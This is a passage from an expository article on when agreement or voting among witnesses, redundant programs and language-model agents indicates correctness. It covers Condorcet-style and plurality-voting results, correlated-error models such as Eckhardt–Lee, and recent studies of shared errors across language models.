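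Huemer later decided that his proof had assumed too much. In *Weak Bayesian Coherentism* (Huemer, 2007), he derived a condition under which two sources with no individual credibility can still support a claim by agreeing. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, his summary of a 2011 paper, states such a condition. Given that the first witness makes the claim, the second must be more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. For agents, this is again the inequality 1 − e > ec, but Huemer's version also covers witnesses whose reports are linked.

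For example, suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that each witness says "yes" half the time in either case, so one witness's report alone is no evidence. Suppose also that the two witnesses always give the same answer if the claim is true, but answer independently if it is false. Two yeses then have a probability of 1/2 if the claim is true and 1/4 if it is false, so hearing them raises the probability of the claim from 1/2 to 2/3. Two noes also raise it to 2/3. Huemer noticed that his condition always has this absurd consequence when each witness is assumed to be worthless alone. He avoided it by redefining a worthless witness as one whose report doesn't change the probability of the claim when the other witness does not make the same claim. He concluded that probability theory alone does not refute coherentism, though he still finds the view implausible.

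There are other replies to the impossibility results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, William Roche reads BonJour as requiring only that a single report leave the claim at a probability of 50%. If the claim's probability was one in a thousand beforehand, only a very reliable witness could raise it that far. Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling Probability Theory and Coherentism*, showed that the results do not cover testimonies that also agree on incidental details. None of these replies helps with the popular false story, because they concern how much credibility each witness needs and how the reports are linked.

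### Why it matters which answer they agree on

P(right | agree) is an average over all the answers that two agents might agree on, so it can be badly wrong for a particular answer. In Laplace's next example, an urn contains 999 black balls and one white ball, and a witness who is right 90% of the time reports that someone drew the white one. The probability that the witness is right is only 0.9%, because almost all reports of a white ball are mistakes about a black one. If a second, independent witness says the same, the probability rises to 7.5%. If the urn instead held a thousand numbered tickets, one such witness would be right 90% of the time, and two who agreed would almost certainly be right.

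Both urns have a thousand possible draws, but someone who misreports a black ball can give only one wrong answer. With e = 0.1 and c = 1, the average formula correctly gives a 98.8% chance that the two witnesses are right when they agree, but nearly all of those agreements are about black balls.

The prior probability of an answer, its probability before anyone reports it, therefore matters as well as the agreement. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann argue that coherence raises confidence in the reports of independent, partially reliable sources if everything else is equal, which it often is not. Bovens and Hartmann (2005) give the example of two witnesses who point to a place on a map of Tokyo. If both point to the same house, they agree more closely than if they point to broad areas that overlap. But a house is a much smaller target, so their information was less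 likely beforehand to be true.

A story that seemed less plausible at first can still end up more credible than a likelier one once several independent witnesses have told it. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in a book by Bovens and Hartmann, calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Their model treats a witness as either perfectly reliable or choosing at random. If each is equally likely, two witnesses who name the same ticket are right 90% of the time when there are two tickets, and 99% of the time when there are a hundred. Agreement favors an odd story in this way only if unreliable witnesses would also be unlikely to tell it. If an urn contains 99 black balls and one white one, and a random witness says "white" half the time, two reports of a white ball are right only 8% of the time.

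McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, objects to the model because real witnesses seldom err at random. Even unreliable witnesses usually try to tell the truth but see or remember wrongly, and liars have a purpose. She describes a lottery with 100 tickets, announced by a woman whose brother owns ticket 1 and has threatened to harm her if she names another. When another ticket wins, she makes a false announcement 25% of the time, and 40% of those false announcements name her brother's ticket. The probability that the announced ticket won is only 8% if she names ticket 1, compared with 83% if she names ticket 2.

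The gap stays wide when a second witness under the same pressure independently names the same ticket. By McGrew's figures, the probability is then 42% for the brother's ticket and 99.96% for ticket 2. Likewise, when two agents read the invoice, their agreement on the figure before tax deserves less trust than their agreement on a total printed nowhere else on the page. A voter that only counts matching answers treats both agreements alike. McGrew adds that people often have only a vague idea of how many false stories a witness could tell, and that real situations are rarely as orderly as lotteries.

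### Agreement as a sign that language models are right

These formulas all require the error rate and the coincidence rate, which the rate of agreement alone doesn't determine. Suppose two agents err independently and agree on half of all questions. If each is right 71% of the time and they never give the same wrong answer, every answer they agree on is right. If each is right 50% of the time and they always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, half of the answers they agree on are wrong. Telling which case applies requires knowing some of the right answers.

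Several studies in 2026 made that check. The largest, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), used 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which date from 2025 and are well behind the best current ones. For each question, a participant drew 50 answers from one model and recorded what share matched the most common one. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

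Agreement predicted correctness, but only weakly. The rank correlation between a model's agreement with itself and whether its most common answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was higher on AIME than on GPQA in every comparison. This fits the theory, since wrong answers can vary more among AIME's thousand possible answers than among GPQA's four options, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

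The full GPT-4.1 model gave the most consistent answers. In 77% of the GPQA cases, at least 80% of its answers were the same, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of the same cases and was then wrong 36% of the time. The larger model was no more accurate overall. Patel and colleagues' Six Sigma Agent accepts an answer once 60% of a much smaller sample of answers agree. Their tasks are easier than graduate science questions, so Ding's error rates do not carry over, but the results show that answers with a high share of the votes can still often be wrong.

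Much of this error was systematic rather than random. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 gave a confidently wrong answer to every participant who asked, even though they wrote their own prompts. Some of the agreement came from the position of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same most common answer on only 35% of them. A few questions also seem to have been ambiguous or to have had the wrong answer listed as correct, which would make the models look worse than they are.

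Ding then compared GPT-4.1 with three models from another company, Anthropic, on 46 of the questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and gave the same wrong answer on ten of them, a coincidence rate of 0.71. The models' preferences for certain option letters would explain a rate of only 0.38. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and also gave the same wrong answer on ten. GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on at most 29 of the 46 questions, so at least a third of the answers it shared with Sonnet or Haiku were wrong. The sample is small, but it suggests that agreement between models from different companies is weaker evidence than it looks.

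When a question has only two possible answers, c is 1. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 models with public weights on claims that a model can only accept or reject, and adjusted for the models' tendency to say "yes". On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. On a collection of simple factual statements, the figure was below 3%. They also proved that, without knowing which claims are true, nobody can guarantee that the share of false claims among those both models accept is below 100%.

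Such a gap is harder to interpret when the right answer is a matter of judgment. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three language models classify what had gone wrong for students in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring sessions. It measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.76 and 0.78 among the models, but only between 0.52 and 0.60 between the models and the labels that human raters had settled on. The models also agreed with each other more than the two human raters had before discussing their differences. The human labels are open to dispute, but the models tended to depart from them in the same direction, as they would if they shared a bias.

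Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if two agents give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measure disagreement without having the second model generate an answer. They use the probability that the second model assigns to the words of the first model's answer, and a low probability signals a possible error. The aim is to catch the first model's confident errors, which its own uncertainty can't reveal. The method works only where the second model would not make the same mistake, because a wrong answer that both models favor will not get a low probability.

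## Does voting need wrong answers to differ?

If more than half of the agents give the right answer, no wrong answer can outvote it, even if all the other agents make the same mistake. A vote among agents that are usually right therefore works without error diversity. Diversity matters when the right answer gets less than half of the votes, because the right answer can still win a plurality if the wrong votes are split among several answers.

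### When most agents are right

The standard formula for how often a majority fails counts only how many agents err. Among five agents, the right answer has a majority unless at least three err. If they err independently, each with error rate e, the probability of this is

10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵

because there are ten ways to choose three erring agents out of five, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five. For agents that are wrong 5% of the time, the result is 0.116%. The formula contains nothing about which wrong answers the agents give, so it needs independence of errors but not error diversity.

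Patel and colleagues use this formula to bound the failure rate of their Six Sigma Agent. They begin their proof by stating that the vote fails when at least half of the agents err and their errors align, citing the diversity assumption. They then drop the alignment condition, so the formula is an upper limit. The proof would be equally valid without the diversity assumption, though correlated errors would still invalidate it.

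Condorcet's theorem about two alternatives rests on the same count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the voters to tosses of a coin that is biased towards the truth: the more tosses there are, the more likely it is that most of them come out right. The theorem also gives a guarantee when there are many possible answers, because all the wrong answers can be lumped together as one alternative. The right answer does at least as well in the real vote, where the wrong votes may split. But with two alternatives and agents that are wrong more than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

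Under a strict majority rule, error diversity does not change how often the right answer wins, but it affects what happens when the right answer does not win. If enough agents make the same error, the vote can return a wrong answer, while scattered errors leave it with no answer. If an invoice total is missing, someone will look at the invoice, but a wrong total may get paid.

### When the right answer has fewer than half of the votes

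Suppose five agents are each right 40% of the time and err independently, and the vote selects the most common answer, with ties broken at random. If all wrong agents give the same answer, the right answer needs at least three votes. It gets them with probability 0.317, so the vote is less reliable than a single agent.

If no two wrong answers match, two right votes are enough to win, which adds 0.346 to the probability of success. One right vote produces a five-way tie, which the right answer wins one time in five, adding 0.052. The total is 0.715. The same five agents therefore succeed about 71% of the time when their errors all differ, compared with about 32% when their errors all match.

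The next table gives the success rate for three error rates. The two middle columns use ten possible answers. In one of these columns, half of all errors go to a single wrong answer and the other eight share the rest equally.

| Error rate of each agent | All errors coincide | Half of errors go to one answer | Nine equally likely wrong answers | No errors coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.884% | 99.957% | 99.979% | 99.998% |
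| 20% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| 60% | 32% | 55% | 63% | 71% |

For agents that are wrong 5% of the time, making their wrong answers differ barely changes the success rate, but it can cut the failure rate almost 50-fold, from 0.116% to 0.0024%, which matters to someone who processes millions of invoices. For agents that are wrong 60% of the time, whether voting is worthwhile depends on how much their wrong answers differ.

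### How popular can a wrong answer be?

In *Epistemic Democracy*, List and Goodin (2001) extended Condorcet's theorem to plurality votes among any number of options. They assumed that voters choose independently and with the same probabilities, and that each voter is more likely to choose the right option than any single wrong one. Under these assumptions, the right option is more likely to win than any other, and its probability of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

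The first result can be proved by taking any outcome in which a wrong option wins, say with 30 votes against 20 for the right option, and swapping the two totals. The right option now wins, and the new outcome is more probable than the original because ten votes have moved from a less likely option to a more likely one. So every outcome in which a wrong option wins has a more probable counterpart in which the right option wins. The second result follows from the law of large numbers. In a large enough electorate, each option's share of the votes is close to its probability, so the most likely option gets the most votes.

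An agent gives the most common wrong answer with probability e × q_max, where q_max is that answer's share of all errors. List and Goodin's condition is therefore

1 − e > e × q_max

If agents are wrong less than half of the time, the right answer is more common than any wrong answer even if all the errors are the same, since q_max, the share of errors that go to the most common wrong answer, cannot exceed 1. If agents are right 40% of the time, the right answer still leads as long as every wrong answer attracts less than two thirds of the errors. If they are right 20% of the time, the limit is one quarter. Above that limit, adding voters makes the most common wrong answer more likely to win.

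The condition resembles the test for whether agreement between two agents makes an answer more credible, 1 − e > e × c, but it is stricter because q_max is always at least as large as the coincidence rate c. Suppose that agents are right 40% of the time, that 70% of their errors go to one wrong answer, and that the other errors hardly ever match. Then c is about 0.49, and two agents that agree are right 48% of the time, compared with 40% for one agent alone. But the popular wrong answer gets 42% of votes on average and the right answer only 40%, so a large enough vote will almost certainly pick the wrong answer.

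A vote of practical size can still fail when the condition is met. List and Goodin calculated how often the right option wins outright. When each voter had a 40% chance of choosing the right option and 35% and 25% chances of choosing the two wrong ones, the right option won 60.5% of the time with 51 voters and 96.5% with 1,001. When the chances were 34%, 33% and 33%, it won only 49% of the time with 1,001 voters. A jury of five or thirteen agents can't rely on such small margins.

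A group can do somewhat better if its members rank all the options instead of naming only one. List and Goodin compared plurality voting with rules that use these full rankings. With 51 voters who each had a 40% chance of putting the right option first and a 30% chance for each of two wrong ones, plurality voting picked the right option 67% of the time. The Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher a voter ranks it, picked it 76% of the time. These figures depend on an assumption about how voters order their second and third choices, which List and Goodin present as only one of many possible.

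### Consensus voting among programs

Software engineers had proved a special case of the result fourteen years before List and Goodin presented their proof as the first of its kind for plurality voting. McAllister and colleagues wanted a voting rule for programs with few possible outputs, where identical wrong outputs are hard to avoid. They described it in a 1987 report and published the work in *IEEE Transactions on Reliability* in 1990.

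Their rule, "consensus majority" voting, is a plurality vote that breaks ties for first place at random. For example, eleven programs with three possible outputs may split five for the right output, five for one wrong output and one for the other. A majority voter would then report a failure, while the consensus voter would have an even chance of being right. They noted that the random choice makes sense only if a wrong output does no more harm than no output.

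Which rule is better depends on the use. For five programs that are each wrong 5% of the time, with one right output and three equally likely wrong ones, the consensus rule returns about 99,947 right outputs and 53 wrong ones in 100,000 tasks. The majority rule returns about 99,884 right outputs and 14 wrong ones, and gives no output in the other 102. The consensus rule therefore returns more right outputs, but also almost four times as many wrong ones.

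Their first theorem concerns how the credibility of an output depends on the number of programs that agree on it. It assumes that programs fail independently and that all wrong outputs are equally likely, so that a program gives any particular wrong output with probability w = e/(r − 1). Suppose that at least a majority of the programs agree. Each additional program that agrees multiplies the odds that the output is right by

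(1 − e)(1 − w) / (e × w)

This is greater than 1 only if 1 − e > w, which simplifies to 1 − e > 1/r. So more agreement makes an output more credible only if each program does better than picking an output at random.

In their table of results for fifteen programs and two possible outputs, if each program is right 80% of the time and eight of them agree, the output they agree on is also right 80% of the time. The fifteen programs then provide no more assurance than one, because the seven opposing votes cancel seven of the eight. If nine agree, the lead grows to three votes and the output is right 98.5% of the time. With two possible outputs and equally reliable programs, only the size of the lead matters, not the total number of votes.

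Under the second theorem, the success rate of the vote approaches 100% as the number of programs grows if wrong outputs are equally likely and each program's chance of being right, 1 − e, is greater than 1/r, where r is the number of possible outputs. With two possible outputs, as in Condorcet's case, a vote among seven programs that are each right 40% of the time succeeds 29% of the time, and a vote among fifteen succeeds 21% of the time. With three outputs, the success rate rises from 47% with seven programs to 53% with fifteen. If each program is right only 30% of the time, which is less than 1/3, the success rate falls even with three outputs, from 27% with seven programs to 24% with fifteen.

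McAllister and colleagues also placed consensus voting between two simpler rules. Its success rate is never below that of majority voting, and the two are equal when there are two outputs and an odd number of programs. As the number of outputs grows, its success rate approaches that of a rule that accepts any output given by two programs. Earlier work had recommended this two-program rule for large output spaces, on the grounds that two independent programs would almost never agree on a wrong output. McAllister and colleagues warned that the rule "can lead to disaster" if wrong outputs coincide.

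#### The simulation with one dominant error

McAllister and colleagues simulated five programs that were each wrong 5% of the time. When one wrong output was dominant, the success rate fell from 99.994% to 99.884%, the same as for majority voting, even though the number of possible outputs rose from four to eleven.

The figure of 99.994% appears to be a misprint. An exact calculation for four equally spread outputs gives 99.947%, and reaching 99.994% would take about fifty possible outputs. The printed figure also conflicts with the paper's other results. In those results, unequal error rates with the same average raise the success rate, yet a group of five programs with unequal error rates reached only 99.979% under otherwise identical conditions. With the corrected figure, concentrating the errors on one output roughly doubles the failure rate, from 0.053% to 0.116%, whereas the printed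 figure would make it a twentyfold rise, approximately.

The conclusion still holds after the correction, since the larger output space still gave the worse result. *Multi-Version Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance* (Vouk and McAllister, 1990) explains this with a simple case, in which several programs share a fault that makes them all give the same wrong output. Whenever an input triggers the fault, the voter receives two different outputs, the right one and that wrong one. The probability that these programs agree on a wrong output is therefore at least the probability of such an input, however many outputs are possible.

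This is why the advice is to assume r = 2 in conservative estimates. The calculation then becomes the formula for majority failure, which can be used without knowing how errors are distributed. McAllister and colleagues still recommended the consensus rule for actual use, because it benefits from any diversity in the errors.

### Weighing votes by reliability

Counting all votes equally can waste information about which agents are more reliable. In one of McAllister and colleagues' examples, five programs were right 95% of the time on average, with individual rates ranging from 87.7% to 99.999%. The vote succeeded 99.979% of the time, so the best program alone would have done better. They suggested that a voting system might give more weight to reliable programs, but left this for future research.

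Leung worked out such a rule in *Maximum Likelihood Voting for Fault-Tolerant Software with Finite Output-Space* (1995). For each possible answer, the voter calculates how probable the observed votes would be if that answer were right. It does this by multiplying 1 − e for every agent that gave the answer and e/(r − 1) for every agent that gave a different one, where e is that agent's error rate and r is the number of possible answers. It then returns the answer with the largest product. In numerical tests, this rule did better than consensus and majority voting, especially when reliability varied widely among the programs.

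The rule divides by r − 1 because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, and this assumption can change which answer wins. Suppose two agents that are wrong 5% of the time read an invoice total as $4,310, while three agents that are wrong 40% of the time read it as $3,980. With ten possible totals, the rule favors $4,310 by about twelve to one. With a thousand, the same votes favor $3,980 by about nine to one. Three independent errors would be very unlikely to match among so many totals, so the rule treats the match as strong evidence that the three agents are right. But if $3,980 is the figure before tax, agents can easily make the same mistake, and the rule wrongly overrules the two better agents.

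A voter therefore shouldn't use the full number of possible answers, r, without checking how errors are distributed. In *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, Kim, Vouk and McAllister applied Leung's rule to twenty real programs whose outputs were decimal numbers, so the full r was enormous. They instead set r to either 20 or the number of different outputs the voter received, and found little difference between the two.

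They also proved that Leung's rule is identical to consensus voting if all programs have the same error rate e and 1 − e > 1/r. The twenty programs had failure rates from 0.4% to 63%, and Leung's rule usually beat consensus voting. The exceptions are unsurprising because the rule assumes independent failures, and these were strongly correlated. For one group of seven programs, Leung's rule was right on 482 of 500 tests and consensus voting on 493, while the group's best program was right on all 500.

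Leung added two refinements. The voter can return no answer if the best one falls short of a chosen probability of being right. It can also return an answer as soon as one reaches that probability, without waiting for the remaining programs, which saves time on easy tasks.

### Stopping when one answer is far enough ahead

A voting system can sample a language model as many times as needed, so it does not have to fix the number of votes in advance. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that keeps sampling answers until one leads every other by a fixed number of votes. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER held a separate vote on each move and completed the puzzle without an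 error.

Let m be the required lead. If m is 3, a count of 3–0 ends the vote, as does 4–1, but 3–1 does not. Meyerson and colleagues knew of no exact formula for a race among several answers, so they assumed that the right answer has a single rival that receives all the wrong votes. The probability that the right answer wins is then

P(right answer wins) = (1 − e)ᵐ / ((1 − e)ᵐ + eᵐ)

They took this from the gambler's ruin, a problem about two players who bet until one is broke, but it can also be proved with a swap like the one in List and Goodin's proof. If we take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins and switch every right vote to wrong and every wrong vote to right, the rival wins instead. Since the winner has m more votes than the loser, the original sequence is ((1 − e)/e)ᵐ times as probable as the swapped one. This ratio is the same for every sequence, so it equals the odds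 that the right answer wins.

If agents are wrong 10% of the time and voting continues until one answer leads by three, the vote fails 0.14% of the time and takes about 3.7 votes on average. A fixed vote among five such agents fails 0.86% of the time. The flexible rule is more reliable with fewer votes on average because it adds votes only when agents disagree.

The required lead also grows slowly with the length of the job. By the formula, when agents are wrong 1% of the time, a lead of four gives a 99% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error. When they are wrong 10% of the time, a lead of eight gives a 98% chance. These figures assume independent errors and the same error rate on every move.

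#### Why a single rival is the worst case

Meyerson and colleagues call the single rival the worst case without proving it, but the proof is short. Suppose two people count the same sequence of votes, one treating all wrong answers as a single rival and the other counting each wrong answer separately. If the right answer leads the combined rival by m votes, it also leads each separate wrong answer by at least m. No separate wrong answer can lead the right answer by m unless the combined rival also does. The right answer therefore wins the separate count whenever it wins the combined one. The formula gives a minimum success rate for independent votes however the errors are distributed, so MAKER's calculation does not need error diversity.

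The formula favors the right answer only if agents are right more than half of the time. With agents that are right 40% of the time, it gives a success rate of 23% for a required lead of three votes and only 1.7% for a lead of ten. But if wrong answers never coincide, no wrong answer gets more than one vote, so the right answer always wins eventually. Meyerson and colleagues recognize this informally when they write that the method needs steps on which no incorrect answer is more likely than the correct one, which is close to List and Goodin's condition.

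The swapping argument also gives a guarantee for cases in between. For each wrong answer, let b be its probability divided by the probability of the right answer. Swapping the right answer with that wrong answer shows that the wrong one wins at most bᵐ times as often as the right one. Adding up all the wrong answers gives

P(right answer wins) ≥ 1 / (1 + b₁ᵐ + b₂ᵐ + …)

Suppose agents are right 40% of the time and have ten possible answers. Half of all errors go to one wrong answer, and the rest are split evenly among the other eight. The popular wrong answer gets 30% of all votes, so its b is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, while b is about 0.09 for each of the others. Waiting for a lead of three votes gives a success rate of at least 70%, and waiting for a lead of ten gives at least 94%. A larger lead helps because the right answer is still the most likely one. If more than two thirds of the errors went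 to the popular wrong answer, waiting for a larger lead would make that answer more likely to win.

### How many agents does it take to outvote f errors?

Patel and colleagues also credit error diversity with reducing the number of agents needed. They write that a system with f faulty members normally needs 3f + 1 members, whereas the Six Sigma Agent needs only 2f + 1. For three errors, that would mean seven agents instead of ten.

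The larger number comes from research on *Byzantine faults*, in which a faulty computer may behave in any way, including maliciously. It applies to computers that must reach agreement by exchanging messages without a trusted coordinator, where a faulty computer can send conflicting messages to its neighbors. Patel and colleagues argue that language-model errors are more like *crash faults*, in which a computer simply stops, because models do not try to defeat the vote and their errors are diverse.

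The comparison with crashes doesn't fit, because a model that errs still casts a vote and a crashed computer doesn't. But 2f + 1 is still the correct number. In the Six Sigma Agent, each agent gives a single answer to one central judge, so no agent can tell different members different things, which removes the need for 3f + 1 agents. If f of the 2f + 1 agents are wrong, the other f + 1 are right and have a majority, even if the wrong agents conspire to give the same answer.

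Voting needs even fewer agents when the wrong answers differ. If f agents err and no two give the same wrong answer, two right votes win a plurality, so f + 2 agents are enough, as in the invoice example with three different wrong totals. More generally, if at most g of the f erring agents give the same wrong answer, the right answer needs g + 1 votes, for a total of f + g + 1 agents. For three errors, this means five agents if all the errors differ, six if two match and seven if all three match.

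All these totals assume that the judge counts correctly, which the Six Sigma Agent's grouping by similarity does not guarantee.

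## How do correlated wrong answers defeat a vote?

Most calculations so far assumed that agents err independently and that all tasks are equally hard. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes agents more likely to err on the same tasks, even if they never influence each other.

In the earlier batch of 1,000 invoices, each agent misreads 2% of the 900 clean ones and 60% of the 100 with an odd layout, or 7.8% overall. If errors were independent across the batch, two agents would both be wrong on about six invoices, but they are both wrong on about 36. On any particular invoice, one agent's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely. But if we know only that one agent erred, the invoice probably has an odd layout, so the probability that the other agent also erred rises from 7.8% to 47%.

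### The Eckhardt–Lee model

Eckhardt and Lee turned this observation into a theory in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They worked on software for NASA, which was interested in running several versions of critical programs such as flight controls. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes their model as the first major breakthrough in the mathematics of diverse programs.

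In the model, each task x has its own error rate, θ(x). For programs, θ(x) is the share that would fail on input x if very many programmers each wrote one. For repeated runs of a language model, it is the share of runs that get the task wrong. The overall error rate e is the average of θ over all tasks, weighted by how often each task comes up.

Once the task is fixed, agents err independently, so two agents are both wrong with probability θ². Averaging over tasks gives

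P(both wrong) = average of θ² = e² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ) is the variance of the error rate across tasks. Under independence the result would be e² alone. Dividing the excess by e(1 − e) gives the error correlation:

ρ = Var(θ) / (e(1 − e))

For the invoices, ρ is 0.42. A variance is zero only if all the values are equal, so errors are independent across tasks only if every task has the same error rate. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. They also warned that a low error rate is not evidence of independence. Programs that never fail on most inputs and occasionally fail on a few have rare but correlated failures.

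To find how often a majority vote fails, they apply the usual majority formula to each task separately, with θ in place of the overall error rate e, and then average the results. Using e instead can be far too optimistic. In one of their examples, 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program, at most 10% of programs fail on any other input, and the average failure rate is 0.02%. A vote among five programs reduces failures about a hundredfold, but the independence formula predicts more than 100,000-fold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs, not the five that formula predicts.

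Eckhardt and Lee's model describes an average over all the programs that might have been written. Two particular programs can fail on entirely different inputs, and then they fail together less often than independent programs would. The model also counts a vote as failed whenever most of the programs fail, even if their outputs differ. They chose this cautious definition because an aircraft may have no safe state to fall back on if its programs cannot agree.

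### What a very large vote achieves

In the example above, at most 10% of programs fail on any input, so each added pair of programs makes the vote more reliable. Adding votes does not help on tasks where more than half of the agents fail (θ above one half). Eckhardt and Lee showed that as votes are added, the failure rate of a majority vote approaches the share of tasks with θ above one half, plus half the share with θ exactly one half.

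Voting helps on a task with an error rate below one half exactly as much as it hurts on a task with an error rate the same distance above one half. When agents are wrong 40% of the time, a majority of five is wrong 32% of the time. When they are wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 68% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee used this symmetry to prove that voting cannot raise the average failure rate if tasks with error rates any given distance below one half are at least as common as tasks the same distance above it. If that condition fails, voting can raise the average failure rate even when agents' average error rate is below one half.

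Adding votes can also lower the failure rate at first and then raise it. Suppose agents are wrong 20% of the time on nine tasks in ten and 60% of the time on the tenth. One agent is wrong 24% of the time overall, and a majority of seventeen is wrong 8.2% of the time. With seventeen votes, the majority is already almost always right on the easier tasks. Adding more mainly increases failures on the hard ones, so the overall failure rate rises towards 10%. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the best number of programs was seven.

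With more than two possible answers, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) prove in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* that, as agents are added, the accuracy of a plurality vote approaches the share of tasks on which the right answer is the most likely single answer. The proof applies List and Goodin's reasoning to one task at a time to show that a large enough vote picks the most likely answer to each task, even when that answer is wrong.

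#### One hard task in twelve

Suppose agents are wrong 60% of the time on one hard task in twelve and never wrong on the rest. A single agent is then wrong 5% of the time overall. The table shows how often a plurality vote, with ties broken at random, is wrong when all errors on a hard task are the same and when they split evenly among three wrong answers.

| Number of votes | All errors the same | Errors split evenly three ways |
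|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| 15 | 6.6% | 2.5% |
| 101 | 8.2% | 0.1% |
| Limit | 8.3% | 0% |

On a hard task, the right answer gets 40% of the votes. If all the errors are the same, one wrong answer gets the other 60%, so a large vote fails on every hard task, or 8.3% of all tasks. If the errors split evenly among three wrong answers, each gets only 20%, and a large vote almost never fails.

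In both columns, the agents err equally often and on the same tasks, so the whole difference comes from whether they give the same wrong answer. Concentrating the errors on a few tasks also matters, because it lets wrong answers outnumber right ones on those tasks. If the same 5% error rate applied to every task, a majority of five would be wrong only 0.12% of the time, even if all the wrong answers to a task were identical.

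The errors also don't have to be split evenly for the vote to succeed. On the hard tasks, the right answer stays ahead as long as no single wrong answer accounts for two thirds of the errors.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that identical wrong answers hide a failure that different wrong answers would reveal. On a hard task in this example, all five agents agree on a wrong answer 7.8% of the time if all errors are the same, but only 0.1% of the time if the errors split three ways.

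#### A test on language models

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested the limit on thirteen language models with public weights, all small by current standards. They sampled up to 30 answers per question on five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Going from two votes to thirty raised average accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the test. On grade-school mathematics, a single answer and the plurality of thirty were each right 34.3% of the time. At least one of the thirty answers was right on 54.4% of the questions, so the right answer appeared but lost the vote on about a fifth of all questions.

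They then estimated how likely each model was to give each answer to each question, and used these estimates to predict how accurate votes of every size would be. The predictions were off by about half a percentage point on average. The test was somewhat easy because the estimates came from the same thirty-answer samples that supplied some of the results. Still, the small error shows that fixed answer probabilities for each question are enough to explain why voting stalled.

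The prompts also asked for the answer before the reasoning, which made the models less accurate and probably made voting look less effective than it usually is. Two models reasoned first anyway, and their accuracy rose by 7.2 and 2.8 points when the number of votes increased from one to thirty.

Raising one model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, lowered the error correlation and made it more likely that at least one answer was right. But the accuracy of the vote did not change, because the extra variety went into wrong answers. More varied errors help a vote only when they make the most common wrong answer less common than the right one.

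### How many votes are correlated votes worth?

A common way to express the cost of correlation is to convert n correlated votes into a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose each agent is wrong with probability e and any two agents have error correlation ρ. The share of agents that are wrong then has variance

Var(share wrong) = e(1 − e)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The factor e(1 − e)/n is the variance for independent agents. The other factor accounts for correlation between agents. Each agent belongs to n − 1 pairs, and each pair adds a covariance of ρe(1 − e). As n grows, the variance falls towards ρe(1 − e) instead of zero.

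Independent agents would have the same variance if their number were

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.2, five votes are worth 2.8 independent ones, twenty are worth 4.2, and no number is worth more than five. Fortuna and Bertalanič take the conversion from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling and credit the variance result for votes to Philip Boland (1989) and Krishna Ladha (1992), who studied Condorcet's theorem with correlated voters.

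The effective number measures how much the share of wrong votes varies, but it doesn't determine how often the vote fails. In the one-in-twelve example, ρ is 0.58, so no number of votes is worth more than 1.7 independent ones. This limit applies to both columns of the table, yet a large vote almost never fails in one and fails 8.3% of the time in the other, where all errors are the same. That is more often than a single agent fails.

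When there are only two possible answers, correlation limits how much voting can change accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that the accuracy of a very large vote then differs from a single agent's by at most 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ). In the one-in-twelve example, this limit is 4 percentage points, and the vote with identical errors loses 3.3. The vote with split errors gains 5, which is possible because it involves more than two answers, so the limit doesn't apply.

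*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the variance formula to explain why adding agents does not guarantee a more reliable majority. That is correct, but a variance that stays above zero does not by itself make a large vote fail. In Eckhardt and Lee's example with failure rates of at most 10%, errors are correlated and the share of wrong votes keeps varying from one input to the next. In a large vote, that share never gets near one half, so the vote's failure rate still falls to zero. Yang and colleagues also describe a more dangerous situation, in which a hidden bias affects some tasks and draws many agents to the same wrong answer. The correlation ρ reflects that these agents err together, but not that their answers match.

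### What the error rate and correlation leave open

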